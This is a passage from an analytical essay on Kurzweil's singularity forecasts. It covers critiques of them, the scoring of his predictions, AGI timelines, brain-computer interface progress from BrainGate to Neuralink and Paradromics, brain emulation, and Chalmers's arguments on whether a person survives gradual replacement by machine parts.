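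The order of events has also changed. In 2006 Kurzweil described nanobots that would expand people's minds around 2030, and wrote that AI would begin to overtake human intelligence "at the end of the 2030s". That order would let people grow along with the machines. In his 2024 book, AI passes human level by the end of the 2020s and becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, when people are only beginning to connect to it.

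### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by *Technology Review* in 2011. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but thought human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works, which they argued does not grow exponentially. Because of what they called the complexity brake, each step in understanding a natural system takes more work than the last, as scientists find more special cases and need more specialised theories.

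Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they overestimated the complexity of the brain's design, which has to fit into the genome, an argument he had also made in 2005. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, most of them redundant, and compresses to between 30 and 100 million. Slightly more than half of that describes the brain as it first forms, which made the brain's initial design smaller than the Microsoft Word program file. Much of the brain's structure is also repeated. The genome contains the cerebellum's basic wiring pattern once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times.

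The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain can be, but not how long people will take to understand it. A few lines of code can produce behaviour that mathematicians need years to explain, and the genome makes a brain only with the help of a living cell and a growing body. Kurzweil also accepts that experience adds about a billion times as much information as the genome contains, and a copy of a particular person would need that information.

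The brake slows AI only if engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it, but they have built capable language models without understanding the brain or, in much detail, the models themselves. AI Impacts considers how fast this understanding grows to be a key disagreement between Kurzweil and his critics, and thinks that settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience. The question has become less pressing for the 2029 forecast, but it is more serious for the merger, because a device that creates new connections between neurons is useful only if its designers know what those connections will do.

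### More computing power, and what people get from it

Quiggin accepted that computers would keep improving but doubted that their usefulness would grow as fast. If their power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. They might then do mostly what they do now, but much faster and almost for free. Computing would become a negligible part of the economy, and the rest would carry on as before. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, each of which would then improve at the speed of computing. Productivity in communications had grown by about 4% a year for decades, he wrote, and by about 70% a year after 1990 in the parts that went digital. Output per worker doubles in about 18 years at 4%, and in about 16 months at 70%.

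Which of these happens depends on how much more computation people buy as its price falls, which economists measure as the elasticity of demand. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is one and they spend the same as before. If they buy more than twice as much, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and if they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks. Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was slightly above one.

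He also explained why better computers may bring only modest gains. If forecasting the weather *n* days ahead takes 2ⁿ units of computation, each doubling of computing power adds one day to the forecast, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in the forecast's length. If it takes *n*² units instead, each doubling makes the forecast about 41% longer, so its length also grows exponentially. Quiggin confused the two kinds of problem in 2005, and a reader corrected him. *Singularity review repost* (Quiggin, 2012) contains the correct version.

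If intelligence resembles the first kind of problem, a billion times the computing power would add only about 30 more steps of the kind each doubling has added so far, because a billion is about 2³⁰. Thirty steps could still be a great deal, depending on the size of each step, but that is different from a billionfold increase in intelligence. Kurzweil's arithmetic is compatible with either outcome.

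Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near, although he would not rule out that information technology might spread through much of the economy and bring unprecedented growth. He thought even a small chance of that was worth planning for. Quiggin (2026) reprinted the review in October in *The Singularity has been postponed* and considered the part about demand the most relevant to current debates. He compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. The comparison fits some forecasters better than Kurzweil, whose final date has stayed at 2045, which was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away in 2026.

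### How his predictions scored

Kurzweil dated many of his predictions, so others can check them. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that in 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86%. Armstrong cites two counts, one of 127 correct out of 147, which matches Kurzweil's figure, and another of 102 out of 108, or 94%.

Armstrong first chose ten of the predictions for 2009 at random. He judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and could not classify one. Because one person's judgement is unreliable, he then recruited volunteers. He divided the relevant part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 predictions, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Only one of the nine rated all 172. A separate group did the same through the website Youtopia.

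In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong repeated the assessment with 105 predictions from the same book. This time 34 people, 24 of whom rated every prediction, made 3,078 judgements. The results were clearly worse than in the earlier assessment.

| | For 2009, nine assessors | For 2009, Youtopia | For 2019, 34 assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
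| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* gives the five grades separately. Of the ratings, 52% were "false" and 12% were "true".

Much of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how generously Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that people in 2009 would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To defend this, he counted each core of a multi-core processor as a separate computer, which few people would do, and said that people would pass a dozen "very soon". The volunteers may have been too strict, since some of them probably did not know how widespread certain technologies had become.

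The percentages also depend on how Kurzweil's text is divided into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one assessor marked the first as false and the second as true, although predicting conventional local roads seems to require little foresight. Many of the predictions also tend to be right or wrong together. Another reader pointed out that a forecaster who is right about Moore's law could turn that one success into a thousand by predicting the speed of computers at a thousand different moments. Some of the wording was also unclear. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers, one volunteer had to ask what Kurzweil meant by a prediction about employees' learning and skill acquisition.

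Armstrong considered even a 30% score much better than chance for such specific claims, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. His judgment of the forecasts is hard to test, because nobody knows what score chance would produce and the study had no other forecaster's predictions for the same years to compare. His criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is well supported, because the score Kurzweil gave himself is about twice the score from the more generous group of volunteers.

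Some readers suspected that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but that his dates are too early. One found it somewhat plausible that everything will arrive ten years late, and more plausible that everything will take twice as long as he expects. For his 2005 forecasts, a ten-year delay would put human-level AI in 2039 and the singularity in 2055, while doubling the time from 2005 would put them in 2053 and 2085. Armstrong expected no such consistent pattern.

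### The predictions about interfaces and the body

A reader who had also graded the earlier predictions found that Kurzweil tended to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change, and did much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps for everyday conversation had all arrived by 2019, though some only just in time. Neural networks were also in wide use by then, which would have seemed a bold prediction in 1999. In the 1980s, Kurzweil had predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player in 1998, and one did in 1997.

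Kurzweil's predictions that computers would move closer to the body did badly. He expected people to wear networked computers in their clothes and jewellery by 2009. By 2019, he expected displays in front of the eyes to project three-dimensional images during phone calls, which could fool a person about whether somebody else was in the room. He also predicted a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch covering the whole body. The assessors rated both 2019 predictions false. Every assessor agreed on five of the predictions for 2019, rating all five false, and Armstrong remarked that virtual reality had hurt Kurzweil's results a lot.

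His first prediction for 2019 briefly mentioned implants. It said computers would be largely invisible and embedded everywhere, in "walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewelry, and bodies". Assessors disagreed moderately about this prediction, understandably, because by 2019 many household objects contained computers, as did pacemakers and cochlear implants, but most people had no computer inside them.

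These glasses and gloves are much simpler than nanobots. They stay outside the body, need no surgery and cannot damage a neuron, yet Kurzweil's dates for them were still far too early. His record therefore supports his 2029 forecast, which concerns software, more than his forecast of nanobots in the 2030s.

People may be slow to adopt a technology that works. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings in 2019 would take place at a distance. Both predictions were false in 2019 and came true in 2020 because of the pandemic, although the technology had been good enough for about ten years. Armstrong had asked for judgements about 2019 itself, so neither prediction counted as correct. If people hesitated that long over video calls, they may hesitate longer over robots in the brain, even if the robots are safe.

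### The 2029 date in 2026

Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and repeated it in 2005, when, according to Quiggin, his ideas met with far more derision than support. The date now falls within the range of ordinary forecasts, although these differ by decades and vary in how they define AGI. In July 2026, it fell between two forecasts on the site Metaculus, August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

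Other forecasters expect AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also said that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI Futures, a forecasting group, found in April 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, which supports the earlier dates if the trend lasts.

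Kurzweil's own definition has varied. In his 1999 and 2005 books, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, and he bet that one would do so by 2029. He has since also said that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do", which includes plumbing and surgery and goes further than the institute's definition. A machine could pass the Turing test and still fall well short of this second standard.

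If Kurzweil is right about 2029 and 2045, human-level AI will arrive 16 years before the merger is complete. For much of that time, on his timetable, people with mostly unaltered brains would share the world with machines more intelligent than they are.

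## What brain-computer interfaces can do, 2004 to 2026

Kurzweil expects devices in the brain to connect the neocortex to the cloud during the 2030s. Today's implants record signals from small patches of the cortex. Their users joined clinical trials because injury or disease had taken away their movement or speech.

### How an implant works

Neurons signal by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A person who tries to move a hand produces spikes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, even if a damaged spinal cord keeps the signal from reaching the muscles. An implant makes use of those spikes in four steps:

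1. Electrodes in the cortex pick up voltage changes from neurons within about a tenth of a millimetre.
2. A chip finds the spikes in the recording and counts them at each electrode, many times a second.
3. A program called a decoder turns the counts into an estimate of what the person is trying to do.
4. A computer produces the output, such as a cursor movement, a letter or a spoken word.

The decoder learns from examples. The person tries to make movements that the researchers have chosen, and the program looks for the spike counts that go with each one. In the simplest decoders, the cursor's velocity is a weighted sum of the counts,

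*v* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where *r* is the count at an electrode and *w* is a weight fitted to the examples. If an electrode shifts slightly or a neuron falls silent, the old weights no longer fit and the user has to calibrate the system again. Daniel Rubin, a neurologist who works on the BrainGate implant, compares this to tuning a musical instrument every day.

A speech decoder has an extra stage. It first estimates phonemes, the smallest units of sound in a language, from the signals the brain sends towards the tongue and larynx. A language model then finds the words that best fit those sounds. The user has to try to speak, or at least imagine speaking. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), a Russian news report, points out that the implant does not pick up spontaneous thoughts or memories.

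The devices described so far read signals from the brain. Others write to the nervous system by sending current into it. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve, and deep brain stimulators relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease. These signals are coarse, and no device can write a fact or a skill into the cortex. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, plans a writing implant called Blindsight that would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a fan site's account of the company's January 2026 report, says Musk was waiting for regulators to allow the first human trials. He expected the first images to be low-resolution, like early Atari graphics.

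Restoring a lost function is also different from adding a new one. A paralysed woman who moves a cursor with an implant has recovered something most people do by hand. The merger Kurzweil predicts would give people abilities that nobody has now, and it would need a device that sends signals into the brain as well as recording them.

### Cursor control, from BrainGate to Neuralink

BrainGate, a consortium of American universities and hospitals, began its trial in 2004 with Matthew Nagle, a paralysed man who received an array of 96 electrodes. In 2006 the consortium reported that people with paralysis could control a computer cursor and a prosthetic hand (Scientific American, *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*).

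Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. The user clicks on highlighted squares in a grid, and wrong clicks cancel right ones:

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (right clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

Here *N* is the number of squares. In a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth 9.8 bits, so a score of 10 means roughly one correct click a second.

| Date | Users | Bits per second | Kind of evidence |
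|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Three participants in a Stanford study | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 | Published study |
| 2024 | Neuralink's first participant, first session | 4.6 | Company report |
| May 2024 | The same participant | 8.0 | Company report |
| January 2026 | A Neuralink participant in his first week | Over 10 | Company report |
| October 2026 | Neuralink's record | 11.32 | Company report |
| For comparison | Able-bodied people with a mouse | 8 to 10 | Company report |

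The Stanford figures come from Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The Stanford participants' devices had wires running out of the head, whereas Neuralink's implant is wireless and sits entirely under the skin. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts.

By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. According to Tesla North, several had reached or passed the range of an able-bodied mouse user. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026), an article in the Polish magazine CHIP, reports that the company raised its record from 10.39 to 11.32 bits per second in October. Neuralink claims that this is faster than most people without a disability, which is plausible, since its own engineers scored about 10 with a mouse in 2024. But a record is one user's best score,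 and results from different laboratories are hard to compare when the grids and the amount of practice differ.

The company also says it has made its decoders more stable. It trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, most of them not labelled with what the person was trying to do. According to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026), the decoders now keep working for weeks instead of days, and some participants calibrate for ten minutes a week, down from ten minutes a day. This may matter more to people who depend on the device than a small increase in speed.

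Musk expected much faster progress. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he predicted 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit per second within five years. The record has grown by about 40% since May 2024, or roughly one doubling every five years. It would have to double about every two months to reach a megabit per second by August 2029. A cursor could not carry that much, because the user still has to find each target and decide to click on it.

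### The threads that came loose

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became Neuralink's first participant in January 2024. He used the implant to play chess and browse the web while lying in bed, which he could not do with the mouth-held stick he had used before. In one week he used the implant for 69 hours.

Within weeks of the operation, some of the threads slipped out of Arbaugh's brain and his scores fell. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) charts his daily best, which dropped to about 2 bits per second before recovering to about 8. The company did not say how many threads had moved, but Arbaugh put the share at 85%, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. He asked whether surgeons could repair or replace the implant, but the medical team preferred to collect more information and avoid another brain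 operation.

Engineers restored his performance with software. They made the recording more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons and improved the decoder and the user interface. If 85% of the threads were useless, he reached 8 bits per second with only about 150 working electrodes. So the number of electrodes was not the main limit on cursor control.

For the second participant, surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on this participant reported that no threads had retracted. According to Popular Science's headline, only 39% of his electrodes worked. Both can be true, because an electrode that stays in place may still have no active neuron close enough to record.

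### Typing and speech

Clicking on letters one at a time is slow, so researchers have turned to decoding finger movements, handwriting and speech. The figures for Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) come from different patients, devices and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Group | Participants | Electrodes | Words per minute | Wrong words | Kind of evidence |
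|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, speech, 2023 | 1 | 128 | 62 | 23.8% | Peer-reviewed |
| UCSF, speech, 2023 | 1 | 253 | 78 | 25% | Peer-reviewed |
| UC Davis, speech, 2024 | 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.5% | Peer-reviewed |
| BrainGate, typing | 2 | not given | up to 22 | 1.6% | Peer-reviewed |
| Neuralink, typing, January 2026 | not given | 1,024 | up to 40 | not given | Company report |
| Neuralink, speech, October 2026 | 1 | 1,024 | 75 | 5.8% | Company report |

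In BrainGate's typing study, two participants tried to move their paralysed fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard, and the decoder identified the intended keys. The faster participant typed 22 words a minute, close to the speed at which most people type on a phone, with a word error rate of 1.6%. He could still speak, though. The other participant, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, typed more slowly.

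Neuralink announced its speech result on 28 October 2026. In the first week of use, one participant with ALS produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The error rate was 5.8%, or about one word in 17. If the result is confirmed, it matches the speed of the 2023 studies with roughly a quarter of their errors. But 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the company has published no peer-reviewed paper and has not said what kind of task the participant did. The task matters because prepared sentences are easier to decode than free conversation. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, adds that nobody outside the company knows whether 75 words a minute is an average or a peak.

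The company plans to recruit about six people for the trial, called VOICE. Its main purpose is to count harmful events during the first year, and speech performance is a secondary measure. The company's eventual goal is 140 words a minute, the speed of conversation.

The best evidence of everyday usefulness comes from UC Davis. In a 2024 study, a 45-year-old man with ALS used a brain implant to speak with 99.6% accuracy from a 50-word vocabulary on the first day of use, and 90.2% from a 125,000-word vocabulary on the second, according to Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024). By June 2026 he had used the system at home for 19 months and more than 3,800 hours, an average of more than six hours a day, and had produced more than 180,000 sentences. His family could switch it on and off without researchers present. He works full time, according to Constantin's *UC Davis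 brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026). This is still only one patient, but a peer-reviewed record of that length is better evidence of an implant's reliability than one good week.

A working implant can also stop being useful. In 2015 doctors in Utrecht implanted a simpler device in a woman with ALS, and for more than three years it was her only means of communication. Its performance later declined, and she stopped using it at home in 2023. The researchers found no technical fault. Scans showed that her brain had shrunk, so the disease had probably weakened the signals the device detected.

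Words per minute are hard to convert into bits because some words are more predictable than others. If all 125,000 words were equally likely, each would carry 16.9 bits, and 75 words a minute would come to about 21 bits per second. But English is far more predictable, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary text carries about one bit per letter, which would put the rate at about 7 bits per second. The language model fills in much of what the brain signal leaves uncertain. This makes the device more useful, but also means some errors will be fluent sentences the user did not intend.

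### An AI agent at the other end

Neuralink has also connected a speech implant to Grok, the AI made by Musk's company xAI. In a prototype, a man with ALS silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and describes a task, and Grok takes control of the computer to carry it out. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* reports that engineers tested this during a 72-hour session at his home. They also added software that detects when he is trying to speak, so he doesn't have to press a button, and sent his synthesised voice directly into phone calls.

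This could restore a great deal of his independence. But the implant carries a spoken command that a healthy person could give Grok through a microphone. The new ability comes from the AI outside his head, so the prototype combines a brain-computer interface with ordinary reliance on AI. How much control he keeps depends on whether he can see what Grok is doing and stop it, as it would with a microphone.

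All these systems remain experimental in the United States. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind meant to supply evidence for approval. By then more than 30 people had received Neuralink's implants, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. China, by contrast, has approved an invasive device for people with partial paralysis.

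### Two hundred bits per second, in a sheep

Paradromics, a rival company, claims in *Think Fast* that its Connexus implant reaches more than 200 bits per second and that this is 10 to 20 times what BrainGate and Neuralink have shown in clinical trials.

Paradromics measured it in sheep. Researchers put the implant in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and played sequences of tones. A program used the neural activity to infer the tones. The score is the mutual information between the real tones and the program's answers, which is how much the answers reduce uncertainty about what the sheep heard. For a demonstration with text, the researchers gave each letter its own sequence of five tones and turned the decoded tones back into letters, which required the sheep only to hear the tones.

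In the sheep test, the researchers chose tones that are easy to tell apart and set their timing. A patient has to produce the signal herself by attempting to say one word after another, and the decoder has no control over when she starts or how clearly her neurons respond. Paradromics puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits per second, a higher estimate than Shannon's, so even a healthy speaker would use only a fifth of the capacity the company reports.

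The test is useful because it measures the hardware separately from the user and includes the delay, which some demonstrations leave out. Ten months after surgery, the implant reached 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. If these results hold in people, the electronics probably won't limit the performance of a speech implant. Paradromics accepts that such tests cannot replace trials with users, so its figure is not directly comparable with Neuralink's 11.32 bits per second.

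### Routes without open surgery

Few healthy people will let a surgeon open their skull in order to use a computer slightly faster. Two companies hope to avoid this.

Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman, announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026. It aims to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons, and to use ultrasound to carry signals in and out. Ultrasound passes easily through soft tissue, but bone distorts it. Researchers who use ultrasound to observe brain activity today usually track blood flow, which takes a second or more to respond to neural spikes that last a thousandth of a second. The molecules would therefore have to respond to electrical activity much faster than blood flow does, and in a way ultrasound can detect. At its launch, the company had a research programme but no product.

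Subsense proposes nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported in September that Subsense had raised $27 million and was doing some experiments on mice. The cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil has joined the company as an adviser on products and vision, and said the aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain.

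Subsense's particles are the closest thing to Kurzweil's nanobots that any of these companies has proposed, but they have no computer or motor and rely on the external cap. Even if engineers solved power and navigation for nanobots, billions of them would have to exchange signals with a computer at the same time. Moving a cursor requires only a rough relation between spikes and movement, and the user can see and correct the errors. An artificial neocortex would need signals that the rest of the brain could treat as its own thoughts, and neuroscientists do not know what those signals would look like.

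### How long until a million neurons?

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at five decades of published experiments in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011). They found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. If it starts at *N*₀ and doubles every *T* years, it reaches *N* after

*T* × log₂(*N* ÷ *N*₀) years

Going from 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, or 74 years at one doubling every 7.4 years. Starting from 1,000 in 2026, the number would reach a million in 2100. To reach a million by 2045, it would have to double every 1.9 years, close to the pace of Moore's law.

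BrainGate's first human participant had an implant with 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's had one with 1,024 in 2024, which is one doubling every 5.9 years. The number of electrodes only roughly indicates how many neurons an implant records, since one electrode can pick up several neurons or none, and two devices are too few to establish a trend.

| Doubling time | A million channels in |
|---|---|
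| 7.4 years, Stevenson and Kording's rate | 2100 |
| 5.9 years, from the two human implants | 2085 |
| 4 years | 2066 |
| 1.9 years | 2045 |

Even a million channels would reach only a tiny part of what Kurzweil has in mind. The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, so a million channels would be one for every 16,000 neurons. Going from 1,000 neurons to all 16 billion would take 24 doublings. At the 2011 rate, that would take almost 180 years, and finishing by 2045 would require a doubling every nine or ten months.

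Progress could outpace the trend. Until recently, small academic groups built most recording devices, and companies with hundreds of millions of dollars may move faster. Musk said in January 2026 that an implant with three times the capability would be ready that year. If he meant three times as many electrodes, that pace would be fast enough to meet the 2045 date, but the trial that Neuralink announced in November still uses the existing N1 implant. Recording neurons with light offers a larger increase. In 2021 a group at Rockefeller University used a microscope to record about a million neurons in a mouse. But the mouse's neurons carried a gene that made them glow when active, the researchers had replaced part of its skull with glass, and the microscope took only about two images a second, far too slow to detect single spikes.

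Other limits become more severe as the number of electrodes grows. Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes produce about 200 million bits of raw data per second, but its radio can send only about one million, so the chip must discard nearly everything except the spikes. A million electrodes would produce about a thousand times as much data. Processing that data uses power and generates heat, and warming brain tissue by a degree or two can damage it. Inserting more threads also means avoiding more blood vessels.

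The extrapolation is therefore weak evidence about any particular year. It is better evidence that interfaces won't necessarily improve as fast as computers just because they contain chips. It also covers only recording from neurons. There is no comparable trend for the number of neurons a device can safely write to individually, and merging with machines would require writing as much as recording.

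### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Uploading would avoid the problem of connecting to a living brain, but it requires far more complete knowledge of one. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, divides the work into recording neural activity, mapping the connections between neurons and building a computer model.

Brain mapping has advanced the most. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. Before slicing the tissue, its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare it with the wiring. A human brain has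 a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

Biologists mapped the wiring of all 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet used that wiring diagram to build an emulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram omits much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another, including chemical signals that spread through the tissue and changes that come with learning.

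Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of a fly's brain in which all neurons followed the same simple rule and differed only in their connections and in whether they excited or inhibited others. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. A model based mostly on wiring can therefore succeed on a well-defined reflex, but this one does not reproduce a particular fly with its own memories, and uploading a person would require reproducing that particular person, memories included.

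### Has any device made a healthy person more intelligent?

No implant has done so, and none of the trials by BrainGate, Neuralink or UC Davis has tried. The nearest result is a 2018 memory study by Robert Hampson and colleagues. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, so that doctors could locate their seizures. The researchers recorded the patterns of spikes that went with successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns during a memory test. Scores rose by about 35%. The stimulation sent signals into the brain, and it improved a mental ability instead of replacing a movement. But the study had few patients, many had poor memory because of their epilepsy, and the test measured how well they remembered images over short periods.

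Stimulating the brain through the scalp needs no surgery, and researchers have tried it on many healthy volunteers. Some studies found small gains on particular tasks, but others failed to repeat them, and none has shown a lasting rise in general intelligence.

A healthy person with today's best implant for reading brain signals would move a cursor about as fast as with a mouse and produce speech at about half the normal speed. She would need brain surgery and regular calibration, and the implant's electrode threads could come loose.

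## Whether a person would survive gradual replacement by machine parts

Suppose engineers had solved every technical problem of brain emulation. A patient would still want to know whether she would be there afterwards. The best-known operation of this kind comes from Moravec's *Mind Children*, and Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, describes it in full:

1. A robot surgeon numbs the patient's skull and opens it while she stays awake. It rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of her brain.
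2. The hand scans the top few millimetres. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and adjusts it until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly.
3. The patient gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the layer and feed the program's output to the rest of her brain. She presses and releases it until she is satisfied that she feels no difference.
4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer.
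5. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out its hand and the old body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens her eyes in a new body.

Moravec wanted people to share fully in the age of intelligent machines. He thought a very long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

The button, which lets the patient compare the program with the tissue it would replace, is a weaker safeguard than it seems because it tests only whether the program sends the right signals. If the signals are right, the rest of her brain receives what the tissue would have sent, so she will report no difference whether or not her experience has changed. By the last few layers, programs have also replaced most of the brain that makes the comparison.

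### Would she still feel anything?

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts, qualia. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, asks what would happen to them if chips replaced a person's neurons one at a time, and each chip responded to every input exactly as its neuron had. David Chalmers, who also co-wrote the argument about Otto's notebook, reasons as follows:

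1. Suppose the all-silicon system at the end has no experience, although it works just as the brain did.
2. Experience must then disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
3. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience, and swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth would switch it on and off. No known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.
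4. If it fades gradually, somebody must be halfway. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, because he functions exactly as before, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown.
5. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. In every familiar case, such people can judge their own experience fairly well.
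6. It is therefore more plausible that experience does not fade at all, and that the silicon system is conscious.

Chalmers calls this an argument from plausibility and does not claim to have proved the conclusion. The argument holds only if chips can copy everything that matters in a neuron's behaviour, and if a rational person whose mind works normally cannot be massively mistaken about her own experience.

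The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could form this new belief, because his remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the replaced neurons did. Some people with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

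The second premise is still open to doubt. The rational people we know all have ordinary brains, and their accuracy may not carry over to Joe, whose reports would stay the same whatever he felt. *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) raises a similar objection to a companion argument, in which a switch alternates between a piece of brain and its silicon copy. Chalmers thinks it absurd that a patient's experience could flip from red to blue without her noticing, but Schwitzgebel does not, provided that the back of the brain still sends the same signals to the front. Chalmers has a good reply, which is that everyone's experience might then be flipping unnoticed all the time, since the molecules in a working brain change constantly. This makes the objection harder to accept but does not refute it.

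Chalmers's conclusion is a version of functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers grants that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

### Would it be the same person?

Even if a patient were conscious after the replacement, they could be a different person from the one who began it. A perfect duplicate of a woman would have experiences just like hers, but if she died, the duplicate's survival would not keep her alive. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an extract from the 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, therefore treats identity as a separate question from consciousness and gives an argument for each side.

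In the pessimistic argument, a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and runs a digital copy of him. Most people would say that the man who walks out of the scanner is Dave and the copy is not. If the copy isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make the copy Dave.

For the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work the same way, and finish after 100 months, a little over eight years. Write Dave₀ for the man at the start and Daveₙ for the man after *n* months:

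- if Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ for every *n* from 0 to 99,
- then Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.

Anyone who rejects the first line has to say that one of the 1% steps kills the patient. If the surgeons made the steps small enough, the objector would have to say that replacing a single neuron kills the patient, yet people lose neurons all the time without dying.

Chalmers adds that if Dave stays conscious throughout, a single stream of consciousness connects the original man to the final system. The case for gradual uploading depends mainly on the premise that such a stream, together with continuity of memory and character, is enough for survival. Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest form of uploading and is "reasonably confident" that people would survive it, but he would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed the brain all at once.

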